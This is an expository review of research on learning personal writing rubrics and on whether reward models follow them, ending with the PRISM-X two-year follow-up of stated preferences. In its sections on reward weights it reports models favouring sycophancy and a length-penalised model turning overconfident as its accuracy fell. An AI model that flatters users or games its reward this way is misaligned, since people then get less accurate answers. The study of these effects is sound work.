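R = { r ∈ R̃ : (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[yᵢ meets r] ≥ τ }

R̃ is the set of proposed criteria, r is one of them, and y₁ to yₙ are the n past texts the generator read. 1[yᵢ meets r] is 1 if the judge decides text i meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, so the left-hand side is the share of past texts that meet it. A criterion stays in the final rubric, R, if this share is at least τ. Qiu and colleagues recommend a high threshold, such as τ = 1, which removes a criterion if even one past text fails to meet it.

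Few criteria pass before the generator is trained. For Amazon reviewers, an average of 0.71 of the ten requested criteria passed, and just over half of the reviewers ended up with no rubric. After training, the average was about four.

With a strict threshold, the judge's mistakes can also remove criteria that a writer consistently meets. Suppose a writer meets a criterion in all ten of her texts, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time, independently for each text. At τ = 1 the filter keeps the criterion only if the judge makes no mistakes, which happens about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so it would delete about two in five such criteria.

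### One exception in eight texts

For example, a consultant's eight past texts might be seven emails and one long report. If the generator proposes the criterion "gives the recommendation before the reasons", all seven emails meet it, but the report gives its reasons first, so the criterion scores 7/8, or 0.875.

At τ = 1, the filter drops the criterion, and the rubric omits a habit she follows in every email. At τ = 0.8, the criterion stays and applies to everything, so the judge will mark down an assistant that structures a long report the way she does. Adding the scope condition "in emails" is a better fix, because the criterion then holds in all seven cases and doesn't apply to reports.

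One report is weak evidence for a scope condition, so the condition still needs testing on her next long report, where it predicts that she will put the recommendation last again.

A similar score can also come from a change of habit. Suppose another writer's ten texts are all emails. The first seven open with the recommendation, and the latest three with the reasons. The old habit scores 0.7 and the new one 0.3, so a threshold of 0.8 removes both. The formula ignores the order of the texts, so it can't distinguish this writer from one who varies at random.

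PARL's instructions discourage the generator from writing scope conditions. They tell it to avoid criteria that match only some of the past texts and to write rules that apply to any future text of the same kind. This makes sense when all the texts are film reviews, but it would work badly for the consultant.

### Training against imitations

A criterion such as "mentions the product" would pass the filter for almost every reviewer. To discourage such criteria, Qiu and colleagues take a text by the same person that the generator wasn't given and have five models write their own versions of it. One model gets no information about the person, another gets a few of her past texts, and the other three are trained in different ways to reproduce users' real texts.

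The margin product measures how clearly the rubric puts the real text ahead of all five:

Γ = Π σ( κ · [S(y_T) − S(y′)] )

y_T is the real text and y′ is an imitation. S is the text's score on the rubric, which here is the average probability the judge gives to "yes" across the criteria. σ is the logistic function, as in POPI's reward, and κ, set to 20, makes small differences in score count for more. Π means that the results for all the imitations are multiplied together.

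If the real text scores 0.9 and an imitation scores 0.8, that imitation contributes σ(2), or about 0.88. A tie contributes 0.5, and an imitation that leads by 0.1 contributes only 0.12. Multiplying makes the best imitation matter most:

| Real text compared with the five imitations | Margin product |
|---|---|
| Leads all five by 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Leads four by 0.1 and ties with the fifth | 0.30 |
| Ties with all five | 0.03 |

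A rubric that every text satisfies therefore earns almost nothing, however consistently the person meets it.

Qiu and colleagues tried two rewards based on this product:

PARL-A: λ · C · S(y_T) · Γ

PARL-B: λ · C · Γ

λ is a constant, set to 10, that only changes the scale. C is 1 if at least two criteria survive the filter, 0.5 if one does and 0 if none do. PARL-A also rewards rubrics that the real text meets well, while PARL-B rewards only the lead over the imitations. The generator writes five rubrics for each set of past texts and learns from their rewards by reinforcement learning, as POPI's profile writer did.

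### Results on reviews, Reddit posts and headlines

The tests used the most recent text from each of 2,242 Amazon reviewers of films and books, 2,452 Reddit users and 827 writers of news headlines. A text passed only if a much larger Qwen3 model judged that it met every criterion in that person's rubric. The table gives pass rates for PARL-A.

| | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
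| Real text | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.832 |
| Best imitation | 0.905 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Lead of the real text | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.331 |
| People with at least one criterion | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The rubrics are good at detecting text that wasn't written to imitate the person, but much worse at distinguishing the person's own writing from the best imitation. The real writing still scores higher in all three tasks, by a statistically significant margin. If 93.1 per cent of real reviews and 90.5 per cent of the best imitations pass, then both pass for at least 83.6 per cent of people, and for those people the yes/no verdicts can't be used to tell the two apart.

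The criteria may be too coarse, or the imitations may be good. The best imitations came from models trained on these users' earlier writing, and a user might be happy to post some of them under her own name. We can't tell which from the pass rates, because no one asked the users whether they would post the imitations.

The best imitators were also among the five methods used in training, so the generator could have learned their weaknesses. That would explain only part of the result, because real texts also beat methods not used in training. The closest of these, NextQuill, had a pass rate of 0.867 on reviews and 0.737 on Reddit posts.

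Training the generator clearly helped. Without it, the real text scored only 0.001 higher than the best imitation on reviews and scored lower on the other two tasks. An untrained model with 235 billion parameters did little better, with leads of 0.007 on reviews and 0.004 on posts and a deficit of 0.022 on headlines. PARL-B beat PARL-A on headlines, with a lead of 0.054, but its lead on reviews was only 0.003, so neither reward is best for every task.

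Qiu and colleagues also gave a judge the same past texts and asked it for a single score from 1 to 5 instead of using a rubric. This worked reasonably well for reviews, but on Reddit some generic machine-written posts scored higher than the real ones, and the scores for headlines showed no clear pattern. Separate criteria seem to work better than a single overall score.

### Bland criteria pass a stability test

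PARL-0, a third version of the system, leaves out the margin product, so its reward depends only on how well a person's own text meets the criteria. On reviews, an average of ten criteria per person remained after filtering. Every real review passed, and so did every review by the model that knew nothing about the person. Every method in the main comparison passed at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

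These criteria do very well by the filter's standard because the person always meets them, but they aren't specific to her. On Reddit, machine-written imitations met PARL-0's criteria even more often than real posts did, with pass rates of up to 98.5 per cent compared with 95.4 per cent.

The same thing happened when the generator received no past texts. Real reviews passed its rubrics 95.3 per cent of the time, more often than they passed the personalised ones, but the best imitation scored 0.018 higher. A high pass rate on someone's next text is therefore poor evidence that a rubric describes that person. Any test of a rubric's stability also needs to check whether the rubric can distinguish the person's writing from imitations.

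Rubrics learned from more past texts were better at distinguishing a person's real review from imitations. With two past texts, the real review scored 0.007 below the best imitation. It scored 0.002 above it with five, 0.019 above with eight and 0.026 above with all ten. When Qiu and colleagues changed the reward to favour longer rubrics, the average rose from 4.0 to 6.6 criteria per person, but the real review then scored slightly below the best imitation.

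The consistency filter still helps. Removing it cut the lead on reviews from 0.026 to 0.011 and coverage, the share of people with a usable rubric, from 99.3 to 90.5 per cent. The fall in coverage is odd because a filter can only delete criteria, and the paper doesn't explain it. Qiu and colleagues may have removed the filter from training but still applied it to the finished rubrics, so the generator never learned to write criteria that would pass it.

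### How much stability PARL demonstrates

Qiu and colleagues describe the criteria that survive the filter as "enduring user traits" and a high τ as a requirement for stability over time. The filter can't establish that a trait endures, because it checks each criterion against the same texts that the generator used to write it. Criteria that accurately describe what ten reviews have in common will pass, even if the eleventh review is completely different. The filter is still useful for checking that the generator hasn't misread or invented something.

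The most recent text is a better test, since the generator didn't see it when it wrote the rubric. People's latest reviews met every criterion in 93.1 per cent of cases, which is decent evidence that the habits lasted until the next review. But the paper doesn't report how much time passed between the texts, and each person's texts were all of the same kind. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that PARL treats preferences as fixed. Testing whether a preference lasts would require asking the same people to choose again.

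Another experiment tested whether PARL transfers to a new product category. A generator trained on film and book reviews wrote rubrics for CD and vinyl reviewers who were not in its training data. Real reviews again did better than imitations, so the generator's skill carries over to new people and products.

However, the generator wrote each of these rubrics from the person's own CD reviews. Nobody applied a rubric based on someone's film reviews to that person's CD reviews or emails. The experiment therefore shows that the method transfers, but not whether a person's criteria stay the same across contexts. One way to test this is to use people who have reviewed both films and CDs.

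All these results also depend on a language model's judgments. If the model equates "conversational tone" with using contractions, it will probably do so every time, and the criterion will look stable even if the writer's tone varies.

### Writing habits and preferences

PARL assumes that people want texts that resemble the ones they write. Some of the example criteria in its prompts make this doubtful. One describes a Reddit user who often starts sentences with a lowercase "i". A writing assistant that capitalized the letter would fail this criterion, but the user might welcome the correction, since many people use an assistant to write better than they do alone.

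Another example criterion requires a review to mention that the book was a complimentary copy. The reviewer may have disclosed free copies in every past review, but she should do so again only if the next book is also free. An assistant that always followed the criterion would sometimes make a false statement on her behalf.

PARL also compares a person's writing only with machine imitations. In the paper's case study, a reviewer of the film *Justice League* remembers black-and-white televisions and calls the price "a steal", while the imitation praises action scenes that are "well-choreographed and visually stunning". The criteria mention casual language, loose run-on sentences, and judging films by how entertaining they are. They fit this reviewer but would also fit many other people who write informally.

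A criterion could therefore earn a high reward by detecting that a human wrote the text, without capturing anything specific to that person. Researchers could check this by swapping rubrics between users. If a user's reviews passed other users' rubrics almost as often as the user's own, PARL would have learned mainly to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Qiu and colleagues show that trained generators write more varied criteria than PARL-0, which suggests that the rubrics differ from person to person, but differently worded criteria could still accept the same texts.

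The appendices add more models, ablations and prompts, but no human evaluation. Qiu and colleagues argue that outside annotators don't have access to a user's true preferences. That is a good reason not to rely on strangers, but the users themselves could judge, and Qiu and colleagues concede that only users can define what they prefer. People who write their own rubrics, as in iRULER, at least have a chance to say what they want. A small study could show people their PARL rubrics and ask whether each criterion describes how they write and whether they would want an assistant to write that way.

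### Learning criteria from a reviewer's comments

Comments on other people's drafts are closer to preferences than a person's own writing habits are. A supervisor who writes "Citation needed!" beside a sentence is stating what she wants from a text, whatever her own drafts look like. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, learn rubrics from such comments in four steps:

1. A model reads the comments in a set of training documents and writes a first rubric.
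2. A second model uses the rubric to predict the reviewer's comment on each marked passage, and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the prediction matches the real comment, and explains the score.
4. A model revises the rubric, with each mismatch still linked to the criteria behind it.

Steps two to four run for ten rounds, and the version that predicts best on a separate set of documents becomes the final rubric.

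Each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies and its boundaries with neighbouring criteria. For instance, one learned criterion requires citations for specific factual claims but not for general introductory statements. When a criterion produces wrong comments, the model can narrow it or split it in two. The consultant's rubric needed this kind of repair, but PARL's filter can only keep or delete criteria.

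Across nine tasks, the average score for matching the reviewer's comments was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. The average was 3.97 when the model was given the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. The task closest to learning one person's preferences used a single reviewer's comments on research proposals, and its score rose only from 3.00 without a rubric to 3.42 with the refined one. This is weak evidence that the method captures an individual reviewer's preferences, because the test covered 43 comments on three proposals and the scores varied between repeated runs by about as much as they rose.

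In the prediction test, the model is also given the locations of the reviewer's comments, so it never has to decide whether a passage needs one. The test may therefore not penalize a criterion that applies too widely. The conditions help the model choose which concern to raise, but the test doesn't measure whether they would stop it from raising one unnecessarily.

Yoshida and colleagues also compared their learned rubrics with reference rubrics, which PARL's evaluation doesn't do. They used six fields of expert writing for which a benchmark supplies a list of criteria. A judge scored the learned rubrics out of 10 on recall (how many of the important reference criteria they covered) and precision (how well they avoided inappropriate criteria).

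| | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, average of six fields | 8.07 | 9.24 |
| Recall, health | 3.00 | 6.80 |
| Precision, average of six fields | 7.99 | 7.80 |
| Precision, cybersecurity | 8.56 | 7.50 |

Refinement helped mostly by finding missing criteria, and more than half of the gain in recall came from health. But a model wrote the comments in this test from the reference rubrics, so the result shows only that the method can recover criteria when the comments follow a rubric. Human reviewers may be less consistent, or may care about things they rarely comment on. A similar test would still be useful for PARL. A model would write ten texts according to a hidden rubric, and the generator would try to reconstruct it.

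### When preferences change too fast for a personal rubric

Personal criteria can also do harm if they rest on outdated evidence. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, found a possible case among simulated users. Their rubrics describe what an assistant should keep, update or discard in its memory of a user. A universal layer covers qualities that matter for everyone, such as completeness and timeliness. A second layer adds criteria for one user, but only for repeated failures that the universal layer doesn't cover.

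For one simulated user, Malia, whose preferences change often, the personal layer treats any preference older than two conversations as stale. For Maria, whose preferences are steady, the layer adds very little. The rubrics guide only the training of the model that manages the memory, so a real user couldn't change the finished assistant's behaviour by editing her rubric.

On PersonaMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated people, the assistant answered 76.8 per cent of questions correctly when trained with both layers, compared with 70.3 per cent when trained with only the universal one. Han and colleagues divided the 20 people into four groups by how often their preferences changed and how often they used the assistant. People with stable preferences gained more from personal criteria than people with volatile ones. Personal criteria reduced accuracy by 4.4 points for the group with volatile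 preferences that used the assistant often. Han and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences changed before enough reliable evidence about them could accumulate.

The drop may be due to chance. The shorter version of PersonaMem has 589 questions, and training used roughly 70 per cent of them. If the comparison used the rest, each group had about 45 questions, and a drop of 4.4 points would be a difference of two questions. The users were also simulated, so we can't infer from the figure how many real people change their minds quickly enough for this to matter.

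The risk is still plausible. A system could guard against it by checking whether each user's personal rubric predicts her latest choices better than a rubric shared by all users. Until it does, the shared rubric is the safer default.

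## Whether a model follows the rubric it is given

An accurate rubric gives its user no control if the model that reads it doesn't follow it. That model is often a reward model, which scores replies or picks the better of two. A system can write several drafts and send the one with the highest score, or developers can use the scores to train the assistant. Some reward models are language models fine-tuned on people's choices between replies, and others are ordinary language models prompted to judge replies. A reward model trained on many people's choices favours what those people liked on average, so a user's rubric has to override that default.

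### Finding the relevant lines in a long profile

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whether reward models pick the reply that suits a described user. They combined the value profiles of 18 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with 16 invented style profiles, giving 288 simulated users. Each style profile sets four preferences for replies: verbose or concise, difficult or easy, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

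GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 24 questions that people had asked chatbots, such as whether family is important. One reply fitted a given value and the other fitted it less well. GPT-4o then rewrote both in different styles, and six reward models had to pick the reply that each user would prefer.

The best model was right 42 per cent of the time without a profile and just under 75 per cent with the full profile, which contains about 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99 per cent.

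That last figure partly results from how Ghate and colleagues selected conversations. They kept only those for which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when given just the relevant statements. The six models they then tested did not include GPT-4.1, and none of the eleven prompts they list supplies only the relevant statements. The 25-point gap therefore seems to reflect both the difficulty of a long profile and the difference between GPT-4.1 and weaker models. It is still reasonable evidence that models can miss a preference they have been given. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, but PairPref found a related weakness in much newer ones.

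Ghate and colleagues also tested pairs in which one reply had the right values but the wrong style and the other had the right style but the wrong values. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by an average of 32.83 percentage points, or a split of about 66 to 34 if every choice counted for one side or the other. The preference for style persisted when the profile contained four value statements and four style statements, so the imbalance between 200 value statements and four style statements doesn't explain it. Stating the priority improved accuracy, which is an argument for letting users set weights instead of leaving the model to infer them.

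Without any profile, most of the models preferred replies that were long, formal and hard to read. A rubric for a user who wants short, warm replies has to change a model's choices more than a rubric for a user who already shares these preferences. If a test included only the second kind of user, a model could appear to follow the rubric while ignoring it.

### Judging with and without the person's criteria

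*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions from different people. Each question comes with about five criteria for what the person who asked it needs from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and the reward models had to pick the one written to meet them.

| Accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
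|---|---|---|---|
| Without the person's history or criteria | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
| With the history and the true criteria | 97.78% | 99.09% | 98.60% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest in the main comparison, and Ma and colleagues put the upper limit for current reward models at 70 to 75 per cent. The models had no rubric in that comparison, so these scores show how often a model can predict what someone wants from general ideas about a good answer. They aren't evidence that the models ignored a rubric.

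General criteria get the model well above the 50 per cent expected from chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the overlap between personal and general criteria. In their example, someone needs advice on communicating with a supervisor about a problem at work. The preferred answer, which most people would also choose, suggests a structured conversation, while the other covers narrow technical matters.

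Differences in quality probably help too. Human raters gave the preferred answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of five, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Both are good scores, but the gap undermines the paper's claim that the answers differ "exclusively" in how well they suit the person. Style may also contribute. A simple classifier trained on other pairs from the benchmark, using only how often each answer contained 150 common function words, was right 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Exact phrasing matters less, since paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

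The test's design also partly explains the near-perfect scores in the second row. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers to meet or avoid certain criteria, then judged them with the same criteria in its prompt. The scores do show that a capable judge can follow a short, relevant list. But the two answers in each pair differ on all the listed criteria at once. A user who edits one line may produce a much smaller difference, so 98 per cent is a best case.

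Ma and colleagues also found that giving reward models the person's past questions lowered the models' accuracy. Training a separate model to turn those questions into criteria recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without a profile. This fits the EVALUESTEER result, in that a few relevant criteria are easier for a model to use than a long record.

Choosing correctly between two finished answers doesn't guarantee better replies. In another experiment, six reward models each picked the best of 16 drafts by a small language model, and a judge scored the winning drafts against the person's criteria. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the original pairs, about 54 per cent, ranked second for the quality of its chosen drafts. Across the six, the rank correlation between accuracy and draft quality was only 0.26. Six models are too few to estimate the relationship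 well, but the result is a good reason to test edits on the replies a user would receive.

### Turning criteria into adjustable weights

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, changed the weights in a large rubric and measured how the trained models behaved. The rubric represents a developer's priorities, not one person's taste. It comes from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, a document describing how the assistant should behave. They built the reward in four steps:

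1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 criteria, each with its own scale. The researchers used 89 of them, choosing those that varied enough between replies and those they planned to adjust.
2. A smaller model (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B or GPT-OSS 20B) scored a set of candidate replies on these criteria.
3. The same model read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates. It picked the best, then the best of the rest, and so on.
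4. A statistical procedure found the weights that made these rankings most likely.

The reward r is the weighted sum used throughout, except that a weight can be negative. The fitting procedure assumes that, at each step of the ranking, the model picks reply i from the remaining candidates with probability

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

If three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being ranked first are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the model's actual rankings as probable as possible.

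The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means changing a judgement to please the user, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. The researchers could see this mistake by reading the weights and correct it, as a user might correct a wrong inference in her own rubric.

To change a model's political lean, Gaebler and colleagues altered two weights in opposite directions:

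r′ = r + (b/2) · σ · (s_conservative − s_liberal)

The two s terms are scores for how fully a reply argues each side, b is the size of the change, and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward among the political candidates. With b = 1, each extra level of conservative argument adds half a standard deviation to the reward, and each extra level of liberal argument subtracts the same amount.

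They then fine-tuned the smaller model on the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt. Only the weights changed from one version to the next. A different model graded the new replies, including some on topics left out of training.

| Change to the reward | Intended effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| More for conservative argument, less for liberal | All three models became more conservative, including on new topics | Harmfulness stayed fairly stable |
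| More weight on four helpfulness criteria | Replies did more of what users asked | Replies became more harmful, and some models became more liberal |
| Penalty on changing a judgement to please or to defy the user | Ratings of a text depended less on whether the user said they liked it | No consistent decline in tests of knowledge and instruction-following |

This is good evidence that changing weights can steer a trained model in the intended direction. The rise in harmfulness is unsurprising, because the researchers chose requests for which the more helpful reply was less safe. The shift towards liberal replies is harder to predict from the wording of the helpfulness criteria, and it was clearest in versions of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative.

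The evidence that little else changed is weaker. Each setting was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The general tests had 200 questions each, so a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about six points. Every adjustment also changed two or four criteria, never one alone.

The method would also be slow for personal use, because the model must be fine-tuned again whenever the weights change. A system that used the weights to choose among drafts could apply new weights immediately, but the study didn't test this.

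### When fixing one fault creates another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report much larger side effects. They trained a small Llama model with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in a reply, which is roughly what a user asks for with "keep it short". The stronger of two penalties shortened the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's expressed confidence in its answers from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent.

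The length penalty very likely caused both changes, since models trained without it showed neither and each setting had four training runs. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models tend to favour confident replies anyway. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so checking it alone would not have revealed the damage.

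The training method may explain why these side effects were larger than those in *From Constitutions to Control*. Gaebler and colleagues selected replies from a fixed set, which limited what a model could learn from a change in the weights. The Llama model wrote new replies throughout training, so it could find other ways to raise its score. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger training on their rubric might also let a model do this. Using a personal rubric to choose among a few drafts should carry less risk than training a model on it.

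Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scoring a fixed collection of replies can't always show whether a correction solved the problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the scorer knows how good each reply is. They recommend measuring the corrected system's own replies, and tracking the feature the correction targets along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### A test for a single edit

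The test below combines parts of these studies, none of which proposes it as a whole. It takes the fixed prompts from Gaebler and colleagues and the measurement of unintended changes from Lamparth and colleagues. Its rewording control adapts the paraphrase check by Ma and colleagues, who reworded answers rather than criteria. Some recommender studies made similar single edits, and the LACE study also tried near-synonyms, but a chat assistant's replies can change in many more ways than a ranked list can.

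1. Fix a set of prompts. Most should be requests to which the criterion applies, and some should be requests to which it doesn't.
2. Generate several replies to each prompt with the original rubric, to find out how much replies vary when nothing has changed.
3. Reword one criterion without changing its meaning, and generate replies again.
4. Change the meaning of the same criterion, leave the rest of the rubric alone, and generate a third set.
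5. Measure the targeted feature in all three sets, along with the other criteria and features outside the rubric, such as length and confidence. People or a separate judge should do the scoring, without knowing which rubric produced which reply.

Suppose the original criterion is "gives the recommendation before the reasons". The rewording is "opens with what it recommends, then explains why", and the edit is "gives the reasons before the recommendation". The results might look like these invented figures:

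| | Original | Reworded | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation comes first | 84% | 81% | 22% |
| Average length in words | 180 | 184 | 236 |
| Reply expresses doubt | 35% | 37% | 34% |

The edit lowered the share of replies that open with the recommendation by 62 points, while the rewording lowered it by three, so the system is responding to the meaning of the criterion. The edit also made replies 56 words longer. The user didn't ask for this, and the rewording didn't cause it. If the rewording had changed the share of replies that open with the recommendation by 40 points, the system would be responding to particular words, and the user couldn't predict what her next edit would do.

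The number of prompts limits how small an effect the test can detect. With one reply to each of 200 prompts, two rates near 50 per cent can easily differ by up to ten points by chance. Comparing replies to the same prompt, and generating several for each, would reduce this noise.

Some unintended changes are reasonable consequences of the edit. A reply that gives its reasons first may need an extra sentence to introduce them, and a shorter reply will usually contain fewer examples. The user has to decide which changes she minds, so a tool that ran this test could show her a few replies from before and after the edit.

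If the edit has no effect, the researcher can test the judge on pairs of finished replies that differ only in whether the recommendation comes first. If the judge still scores the old order higher, it isn't applying the edit. If it scores the new order higher, the fault is elsewhere. The system may not be using the judge's scores, or all its drafts may open with the recommendation, so the judge has no alternative to choose.

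## PRISM-X: asking people again after two years

Most of the studies so far observed each person for one session or a few weeks, so they can't show whether a description of someone's preferences still holds a year or two later. Kirk and colleagues could check this because, in September 2025, they went back to 530 people who had described their preferences and rated chatbot replies about 22 months earlier. The participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

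In the original study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people each wrote two to five sentences about how an AI should behave, whatever the task, and then talked to chatbots. At the start of each conversation, they rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers collected both the written statements and the ratings to see where people's choices departed from what they had written. They gathered about 68,000 ratings, roughly 46 per person.

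### Four models, compared blind

In 2025, each participant had four rounds of conversation: one about anything they liked, one about something that reflected their values, one about a controversial subject, and one about their emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 study had not covered. In each round, the participant typed an opening message, saw replies from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models appeared in random order under labels such as "Model A".

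| Model | How the researchers made it | What it had about this person |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, as Meta released it | Nothing |
| Pooled | The same model, fine-tuned on everyone's 2023 ratings | Nothing |
| Individual | The same model, fine-tuned on the same ratings, with an embedding for each person | An embedding ten tokens long |
| Prompted | Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters, not fine-tuned on the ratings | Demographics in the prompt, with or without a text profile by GPT-4o |

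The individual model builds each person's embedding from a set of components that everyone shares:

eᵢ = wᵢ₁V₁ + wᵢ₂V₂ + … + wᵢₖVₖ

V₁ to Vₖ are the shared components, and the w terms are person i's own weights. Training adjusts the components, the personal weights and the language model together to raise the probability of the reply the person preferred relative to the one they rejected. Part of the training uses a generic identifier instead of the person's own, which gives the system an embedding for people who were not in the training data.

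The formula resembles a rubric's weighted sum, but the components have no wording, so a user couldn't check her weights by reading them.

### What people kept from their 2023 statements

After the last round, each participant saw their own statement from 2023, and 488 of the 530 (92.0 per cent) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Kirk and colleagues then invited everyone to edit the statement until it represented their preferences, and 248 people (46.8 per cent) made changes. Their edits averaged 121 characters, counted as the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the old text into the new one.

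Kirk and colleagues conclude that stated preferences remained relatively stable and call the edits small. But 121 characters is about twenty words, which is a whole sentence in a statement of two to five sentences. The character count also ignores meaning, since changing "always give your opinion" to "never give your opinion" takes six character edits, while correcting the punctuation and spelling of a long statement could take more.

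The two percentages also imply that at least 206 people agreed that their statement still held and then edited it. Many participants must have taken "still represents my preferences" to mean "more or less represents them". That would be good enough for a general description, but a rubric that is mostly right could still contain one criterion that makes a user's emails worse.

GPT-5.4 sorted the edits into nine types. Some people only corrected their wording, while others softened, dropped or replaced a rule. Edits of one type in effect added scope conditions, such as separate rules for research and creative writing. The 2023 question had already invited people to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, so these participants were adding conditions they had left out the first time.

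Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 extract the topics from each statement, and grouped them into 20 clusters. Only one cluster became significantly more common, with the share of people who wanted guidance tailored to them rising from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent. However, participants started from their old text, so any topic they left alone counted as unchanged. Asking them to write a new statement before showing them the old one would have been a stricter test of stability over time.

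The participants' experience with AI changed far more than their statements did. The share who used language models daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4 to 2.1 per cent. The statements may have changed less because the participants' preferences were robust to this experience, or because the statements were too general for any experience to contradict.

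### What 92 per cent agreement shows

People readily agree with general descriptions of themselves, a tendency now known as the Barnum effect. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reports a classroom demonstration in which students all received the same personality sketch, with lines from a newsstand astrology book. The students thought the sketches were individual and rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Forer pointed out that a description can be true of everyone and therefore useless for telling people apart, just as having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another.

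Sketches of this kind often describe the reader as outgoing at some times and reserved at others, which can hardly be wrong because the times aren't specified. A scope condition can fail a test because it specifies when a preference applies.

A participant's agreement with a statement they had written is weak evidence that it captures anything particular to them. Common topics in the PRISM-X statements included honesty, factual accuracy, politeness and freedom from bias, and most people would probably also agree with a stranger's request for honest, unbiased answers. *The Barnum Effect*, a university teaching page, goes further and concludes that "Self-validation is no validation". That is too strong for PRISM-X, because participants had written the statements themselves and were free to change them.

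PRISM-X also contains a result that resembles Forer's. After reading the opening replies, participants picked the one that felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4 per cent of trials it was also their favourite. They picked the pooled model's reply as most personalised about one and a half times as often as the generic model's, although neither model had any information about them. They picked the prompted model's reply, which was based on such information, only 0.8 times as often as the generic model's. People seem to have judged how personalised a reply was largely by how much they liked it.

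The procedure that Kirk and colleagues describe has no decoy, such as another participant's statement. Suppose each person had rated both their own statement and a stranger's, and 92 per cent had accepted their own. If 88 per cent had also accepted the stranger's, the statements would mostly express what everyone wants. If only 45 per cent had, the statements would be fairly specific to the people who wrote them.

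Neither statement should carry a label, because people may want to appear consistent with what they said before. It would also help to have a model paraphrase both, since someone might recognise her own wording even if she no longer holds the views.

People may also fail to notice when a text no longer matches what they want. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent counting those they reported afterwards.

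Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) found it with jam and tea, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* has since found it with AI-written texts.

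This is a reason to distrust casual approval, but it applies only partly to PRISM-X. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if they had been asked to look for them. Participants in PRISM-X had to look for mismatches, and almost half changed something, so inattention can't explain all of the agreement. It could explain some of the agreement among the 282 people who changed nothing, who reached this question at the end of a paid session that averaged 52 minutes.

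The researchers could also measure this with a decoy. They could reverse one preference in a person's own statement, for instance by turning a request for the AI's opinion into a request for neutrality, and count how many people corrected it. If only a third did, an unedited statement would be weak evidence that the person still meant it.

### How well people's choices agreed with each other

Participants ranked the four models and then rated them, so Kirk and colleagues could check whether the two answers agreed. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

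They compared the complete orders with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that the ranking and the ratings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. If someone ranks the models A, B, C, D but her ratings put B ahead of A, five pairs agree and one doesn't, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The mean in PRISM-X was 0.57. If there were no ties, the two orders agreed on an average of about 4.7 of the six pairs.

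People named a different favourite almost a third of the time when asked about the same conversations within minutes. Some of these contradictions must be trivial, since moving a slider from 70 to 72 can change which model comes first. Still, the 68.8 per cent self-consistency rate is the benchmark for any rubric used to predict a person's favourite here.

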